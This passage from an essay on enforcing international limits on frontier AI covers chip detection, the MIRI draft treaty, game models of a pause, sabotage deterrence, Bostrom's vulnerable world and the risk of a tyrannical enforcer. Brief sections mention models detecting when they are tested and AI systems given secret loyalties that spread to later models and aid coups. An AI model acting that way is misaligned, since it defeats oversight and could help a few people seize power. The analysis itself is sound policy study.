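Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images cannot reliably reveal data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips. They base this on one study, in which a program that searched such images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, since one that draws 0.1 megawatts is among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. If a government hid its chips, searchers could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

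Inspectors could rely largely on satellites to police Aguirre's cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, at least for now, but not MIRI's cap, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month. Enforcing a cap that low would depend on sales records, informants and investigations of smuggling. Better algorithms make the search harder every year. If the cap has to fall by two-thirds a year to hold capability steady, the clusters that inspectors need to find shrink at the same rate, from 100,000 chips to 10,000 in about two years.

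Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. The approval step is the weak point because the Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let members refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has yet used this provision. The drafters expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites, and they would have members offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

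### Inside a declared site

Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted use of existing AI services from forbidden training. They could station staff on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also have operators connect the chips with slow cables. This would make large-scale training impractical, because it requires the chips to exchange results constantly, but trained models could still answer users' questions.

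Operators would also declare what each chip had been doing, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. A small sample can be enough. If an operator falsified 300 records and inspectors reran a random 1% of all records, they would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, assuming that false records always fail the test.

If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this fallback makes declared sites easier to deal with, because officials can cut the power to a whole building at once. It would do little if a government refused to let inspectors in. The draft allows lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, which would make the treaty easier to sign but give each side a reason to suspect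 those sites most.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a long pause, relies on similar checks, which Gan (2026) summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Researchers also have to work openly, whereas the MIRI treaty would ban much of their research.

Plan A assumes that inspectors will find nearly all the chips. How much the remaining chips matter depends on how research speeds up with compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. A secret project with 1% of the leading developer's compute would then take ten years to make the progress the leader makes in one. This roughly fits an estimate from a contributor to Plan A that a hidden project could become decisive after somewhat more than a decade. The project would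 need much less time if it stole a finished model or discovered a far better algorithm.

### Checking a ban on research

Research is harder to detect than large-scale training because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in two leading models with fewer than eight H100s, less than half the number that the MIRI treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to be sure an idea worked at scale would eventually need a cluster that inspectors could find.

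They would also need skilled people. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and he expects most of them to obey the law. His guess, which he calls speculative, is that a ban would reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

Scher lists 28 methods in rough order of priority but does not score them for intrusiveness or reliability. For secret projects he favours whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblowing is among the least intrusive methods, and governments can pay whistleblowers. The American securities regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than \$2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search their homes and computers under international warrants. Lie detectors are not reliable enough to settle a case, but Scher thinks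 a suspicious result might justify a closer look.

Inspectors could work full time on site at companies that have declared themselves, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Companies could instead keep records for inspectors to request, which would intrude less but give weaker evidence. Inspectors could also ask five employees from different departments to sign a statement that nobody is doing forbidden research. This would take little effort but would not stop a competent cheat.

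Scher prefers automated checks for these companies because such checks can protect trade secrets. An AI system would read all the research code and report only possible violations to a person. The system would have to be hard to fool, and outsiders would need proof that the company had submitted all its code. A similar program could monitor what people ask AI models to do, though users might disguise forbidden research as permitted work. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability. These tests can raise suspicion but can't prove a violation, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

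One of Scher's most useful suggestions is to check every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still make discoveries on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use those discoveries on a monitored cluster without showing inspectors the new code.

If AI learns to do most AI research, a secret project will mainly need hidden chips and a copy of a capable model. It will need few people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason, and he would try to stop anyone from developing or spreading models that can do such research. But some close monitoring would become easier to justify, because watching an AI system at work raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching an employee.

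### What exists today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Some checks could start with export controls, which already require American officials to consider where chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to walk. The paper argues that such checks would also give governments practice for a later AI agreement.

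Other tools are still designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, which would give both sides evidence of how the chips were used. As its title indicates, the two sides would not need a processor that both trust. The method would not help to find undeclared data centres.

| Tool | What inspectors would learn | Status |
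|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared sites | Which chips are there and whether they are running | Ready |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Ready for sites above about 10,000 H100s |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether a secret project exists | Ready |
| Video tours of data centres | Whether chips are where the owner says | Fairly established |
| Audits of rented cloud capacity | How much compute each customer gets | New |
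| AI review of research code | Whether staff are doing forbidden work | Related tools exist, but not proof that a review is complete |
| Records of a cluster's outside traffic | Evidence of what the chips did | Proposed |
| Meters and remote locks inside chips | How someone is using each chip | Years of development for the secure versions |

Scher and colleagues expect it will take another two to five years to develop chip-level mechanisms that can resist a competent government. Until then, an agreement would depend mostly on people inspecting buildings, and on governments allowing them in.

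### How long an agreement could hold

Gan, an economist, asks whether two rival countries could trust each other to keep a pause. His model starts with a follower that learns partly from the leader. Let $G_0$ be the leader's initial advantage in capability, $a$ the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts and $a$ stays constant, the follower catches up after

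$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up over time, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. It needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries pause but keep buying chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumes work has more compute to use. It would catch up in 8.61 months if it resumed a year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it resumed after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice and respond.

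Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Let $m$ be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and $w$ the months available for a response. The chance that a cheat escapes notice is $e^{-mw}$, so keeping the agreement pays when

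$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1\,(1-e^{-mw}).$$

This requires $mw$ to be at least $\ln(2.2/1.5)$, or about 0.383. Monitoring reduces the value each country receives by $27m$, and a shared pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept $m$ above $1.5/27$, or about 0.0556. The time to respond, $w$, must then be at least $0.383/0.0556$, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lose each country more than it gains from a shared pause.

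Even before that date, the agreement might fail against a reckless government. In this model, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating catches a cheat in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. By then a cheater could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so Gan's game no longer applies. That doesn't necessarily mean cooperation fails. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even at the start.

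Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, assumed the growth of compute, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so none of the main inputs is a measurement. The date when the agreement stops holding depends most on compute growth and monitoring costs. The agreement holds only until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, or if the leader needs two months to restart after finding a cheat. More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost.

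The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a follower gains a lasting advantage even by passing the paused leader temporarily. But in his simulation, a leader that never responds and restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the highest level of capability first, so the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating if only the final winner matters.

The agreement can last only so long because chips accumulate during the pause. The MIRI draft would slow this accumulation by letting the United States and China cap the yearly production of AI chips. Gan suggests another remedy, in which both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and in his example it extends the agreement to month 25.5.

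### Restarting, sanctions and chip denial

A country that discovers a breach can resume its own development. The threat to do so deters only if the country would rather race than wait while its rival advances, so a government that greatly fears a race can't easily deter others by threatening one. In Gan's main example, the country would race, because racing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.6. But when he uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, under which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather wait during the first six months of the pause.

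Sanctions avoid this problem because they punish the cheat without making AI more dangerous. Suppose they lowered the payoff of a country caught in time from 1 to 0 on Gan's scale and didn't affect any other country. The response time needed would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and the agreement could hold until around month 30. In reality, sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and they can take years to work. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to the main limits on it in 2015.

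Members could also refuse to sell chips to the offender. This would hurt a country that imports them, but only gradually, since the chips it already has would keep working for years. A country with its own chip industry would suffer less.

Under the MIRI treaty, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As with inspections, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The formal penalties would therefore work best against other countries, and the two powers would have to deter each other by other means.

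### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could deter an AI race without any treaty. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A state that built superintelligence alone might dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all.
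2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would want to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They could discover the project and damage it, by corrupting its training run, attacking its power supply or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres.
4. A state that expected this would not try to build superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this already described relations between the great powers. They wanted governments to make the threat clearer and more stable, for example by agreeing on an order of escalation and placing large data centres away from cities. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites in their treaty because they think data centres can be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

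Critics doubt the third premise most. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that rivals can't reliably see how close a project is to superintelligence. Their spies may count the chips in a data centre but miss a new algorithm that gets far more out of those chips. The rivals might then strike too late, or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information, since a major project involves many people and large facilities that foreign intelligence services can penetrate. The reply is convincing for an enormous new training run but weaker for automated research in an existing data centre, because outsiders may be unable to tell such research from ordinary commercial work.

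Attacking a nuclear power could also start a war. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster of size $H$, and that an attack would prevent it but has a probability $q$ of starting a war of cost $W$. Attacking makes sense only if

$$pH > qW.$$

If the disaster and the war would be equally bad, a government that sees a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of war should hold back, and its rival may count on that. Supporters of MAIM reply that a government can begin with covert sabotage, which has a much lower $q$, and keep bombing in reserve. But when sabotage is covert, a government whose training run failed by accident might easily blame a rival. The cause of an incident can take time to find, as when OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

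Sabotage may also just delay a determined state. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and installed many more, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites. Iran, unlike the United States or China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. An AI project that kept copies of its work elsewhere might recover faster than Iran did, though it could not quickly replace a large data centre.

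The MIRI draft would formally allow force as a last resort. If credible evidence showed that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The member would normally have to try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It would also have to name its targets publicly and explain what would end the attack. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate.

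These terms might prevent some wars between members, but the draft also authorises attacks on states outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise. Any member could decide for itself that the evidence was good enough to attack. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

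## The danger of a power able to enforce limits

Enforcing a worldwide limit on unwilling states requires the means to overpower them, such as the bombing that the MIRI draft treaty would allow as a last resort. An organisation with enough power to do this would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligent AI, as long as it could defeat any threat to its supremacy.

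### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that civilisation might not survive without much stronger enforcement than it has now.

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back.
2. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.
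3. The world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
4. If people draw a black ball in that condition, devastation is extremely likely.
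5. Secrecy, deterrence and restraint in particular fields would protect against some black balls but not all of them.
6. General protection therefore requires extremely effective policing within states, and global governance strong enough to bind the states themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept such a simple secret for long. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

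Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Who does the damage | His imaginary example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A few malicious individuals (Type 1) | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Preventive policing in every country |
| Powerful states with a reason to attack (Type 2a) | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
| Millions of people, each doing slight harm (Type 2b) | Global warming of 15–20°C | Rules that every state enforces |
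| Well-meaning people who miscalculate (Type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone shares it |

He mentions a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example of Type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

Changing people's motives would help little with Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the risk by only 5–10%, since nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose the number required could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers then makes a difference only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is $\log_{10}(2)/4$, or about 7.5%.

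To show what strong policing could look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send police or a drone. He calculates that at about \$140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. The \$140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, not an estimate of the current cost.

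Mistakes would be a larger problem. Suppose the software flagged 99% of plotters and only one innocent person in a thousand. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people were a plotter, even this fairly accurate system would flag about 7,900 plotters and eight million innocent people, or roughly a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

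He does not recommend building it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the possibility that it is true as a reason to want more surveillance and global governance, but says other reasons could outweigh this one and does not judge whether they do. He acknowledges that a despot could use such a system to prevent rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. His practical suggestions are much milder, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

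He also considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, because a new danger might emerge with only days of warning. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made apparatus for anyone who gained control of it, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might be less dangerous than a hasty one begun in a crisis.

The argument for general protection is persuasive only if a black ball could come from almost any area of technology. Guarding against one particular technology requires a much narrower power, and how narrow depends on how hard the technology is to make.

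### How an enforcer could become permanent

The opposing argument starts from the same abilities.

1. To enforce a worldwide limit, an organisation has to be able to find and defeat anyone who breaks it.
2. Its leaders could use the same abilities against anyone who tried to remove them.
3. Past tyrannies ended because foreigners defeated them, successors softened them, or soldiers and officials stopped cooperating.
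4. A world authority would have no foreign rivals, and AI could replace its soldiers and officials.
5. If such an authority became tyrannical, it might therefore last indefinitely.

The economist Bryan Caplan gives much of the historical evidence in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, and were secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Their successors relaxed the system, although conditions had already improved. Caplan thinks they did so mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by closing its borders, as North Korea does, but then it learns little from abroad and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, because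 its officials would have nothing to compare it with and no rival could overtake it. Its subjects would also have nowhere to go, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out.

Caplan doubts that surveillance alone would prolong such a regime, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to Soviet rule came from secret sceptics inside the party, so he worries more about brain scans that could expose them, or medicine that kept a dictator alive forever. An AI system that preserved a founder's goals, as in the lock-in scenario described earlier, would also prolong such a regime.

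In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. This is a guess, as he more or less admits, and his evidence is thin, since the collapses of the Soviet bloc were connected and so amount to one observation. He also accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be worth taking if humanity were otherwise doomed, so his disagreement with Bostrom is largely about the odds. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system of separate states does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once no free country remained outside it.

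People who seize power have always needed others to fight, administer and keep quiet. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this need.

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone.
- Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. If those models helped to build later ones, the loyalty could spread into systems that armies and ministries buy.
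- A few people could have sole access to the best AI, and use the equivalent of an enormous expert staff to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military computers.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 100 units, and each commander has only a 5% chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If copies of one model run all the units, and the copies all make the same decision with the same 5% chance of refusing, the chance is 95%. Real plotters can manage without some units, so this example exaggerates the difference, but it shows that an army would lose a safeguard against coups by replacing people who can disagree with one another with copies of one model.

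An organisation that enforced limits on AI would be especially open to abuse if it kept advanced AI for itself, because only its staff would have access. The risk is smaller if the limits also bind the enforcer, but it remains, because systems well below superintelligence might be good enough to monitor a population or control armed drones.

### From data centres to bedrooms

Enforcing a limit on frontier AI now resembles policing a technology that needs a huge data centre, but as algorithms improve it could become more like policing one that anybody can build at home. Suppose a dangerous system needs $10^{27}$ FLOP today, the requirement falls to a third of its previous value every year, and an H100 chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The table gives the number of chips needed to train the system in one year.

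| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed | Whom the enforcer has to watch | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{27}$ | About 80,000 | A few companies and governments | Satellites, inspectors in data centres |
| 5 | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | About 330 | Thousands of businesses and universities | Chip registers, entry to ordinary premises |
| 8 | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | About 12 | Small firms and rich hobbyists | Tracing of individual sales, informants |
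| 10 | $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ | 1 or 2 | Anyone with about \$30,000 to \$60,000 | Searches of homes, monitoring of personal computers |

The pace is uncertain. If the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.8 a year, near the low end of the range that Ho and colleagues estimated, training would still take more than 200 chips after ten years. Better chips would shorten the timetable.

In the first row, enforcing a limit on AI needs agreement between governments and hardly any surveillance of private life. Caplan's objection is fairly weak there, since people could speak, travel and vote as before. His objection is strongest in the last row, where the enforcer needs something like the Panopticon, but so is Bostrom's case for strong policing, because any one of millions of people could do irreparable harm.

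Few people want to blow up a city with a home-built bomb, but many might train a forbidden AI system at home for profit or out of curiosity, believing they could control it. Most of them would fear prison, so an enforcer could rely more on ordinary punishment than it could against the would-be destroyers Bostrom describes. However, one person who overestimated their control might be enough to cause a disaster.

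Governments could slow the movement down the table by restricting research into cheaper training, as the MIRI draft proposes. Bostrom would similarly discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because the process needs a smaller plant, which is easier to hide, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy wouldn't make up for that. Restricting AI research would mean watching thousands of researchers closely. They would lose real freedom, but the aim is to avoid having to watch everyone later.

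### Safeguards on the enforcer

One safeguard is to monitor chips rather than people. Officials who know only where each chip is and how much it computes learn nothing about anyone's opinions. They could still abuse a remote off switch, for instance to disable an opposition newspaper's servers before an election. Buterin's weekly authorisation would prevent such targeting because the same signatures keep every chip running. However, inspectors would miss research done on paper or on a few unregistered chips, and the method would stop working once ordinary computers were powerful enough for the restricted research.

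Rivals could also inspect each other, with no authority above them. This would leave no world police force for anyone to capture, and each country would still have a foreign rival. But enforcement would be weaker, because either side could refuse an inspection or leave the agreement. Mutual inspection would also not protect anyone else if the two powers decided to share a monopoly. Caplan thinks a handful of totalitarian states, like the three in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could also be very stable, since none of them would offer an example of a better life.

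Dividing control makes abuse harder, but it also makes legitimate action slower. Suppose three bodies must all approve a raid on a suspected site. If each has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's influence, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a justified raid, at least one will refuse 27% of the time. If only two approvals are needed, the chance that a tyrant influences enough bodies to approve a raid and the chance that a justified raid is blocked are both 2.8%. These numbers hold only if the bodies fail independently. If all three relied on the same AI model, and that model were secretly loyal to someone, they could all be compromised at once, so they would need different AI suppliers as well as separate offices.

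Bostrom suggests a similar division for surveillance data, an approach he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

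An expiry date forces the enforcer to ask for its powers again. If an authority has a 0.2% chance each year of turning tyrannical, the chance is about 2% over ten years and 18% over a century, so ending it after ten years avoids most of the danger. But states that want to race can prepare and wait for the date, and the threat may outlast the authority. Legislators also tend to renew expiring powers. The American Patriot Act of 2001 set an end date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is useless against an authority that has become strong enough to ignore it. Roman dictators traditionally served for at most six months, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Caesar took it for life.

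Courts could require evidence before a search and compensate people whom officials wrongly accuse. But judges take time, which matters if a hidden project is weeks from success. They also often depend on secret evidence that only the government can explain. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves intelligence surveillance refused 11 of almost 34,000 applications. Its defenders reply that officials withdrew or rewrote weak applications before the court could refuse them, so the figure overstates how compliant the judges were.

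A court also has no troops. Its orders work because officials and police obey them, and loyal AI would replace that cooperation. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to agree that AI systems will refuse to help with a coup, and to have outsiders test the systems for secret loyalties. An enforcer whose AI systems refused unlawful orders would be less dangerous, but it might hesitate in a real emergency when the law was unclear. The tests would also have to detect loyalties that their creators had hidden.

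### Power without limits

Power could become concentrated even without a world authority, because the winner of an unrestricted race might gain as much as that authority would have. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that a stable totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No past state came close to doing this, but advanced AI might help with every part of it.

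AI could turn a small lead into a large one. If it made research ten times faster for the leader alone, the leader could do in seven months what would once have taken nearly six years. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to subdue the world, because modern communications would spread the knowledge. Companies have copied each other's methods quickly, which supports his view. But rivals who learn a method still need the chips to use it, and the leader might attack those chips first.

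A world authority would at least have a charter, and its founders could build in safeguards before it had much power. A race might leave a few executives or officials in control, though nobody had chosen them for the role. But it could also end with several closely matched developers and no one in control, whereas a world authority would start with a monopoly of force.

The details of a limit therefore affect how power is distributed. A treaty that exempted military laboratories, or allowed only one laboratory to continue, would give a few people the exclusive access to advanced AI that makes a coup easier. A cap that also bound its enforcers would deny everyone that access, for as long as inspectors could verify compliance.
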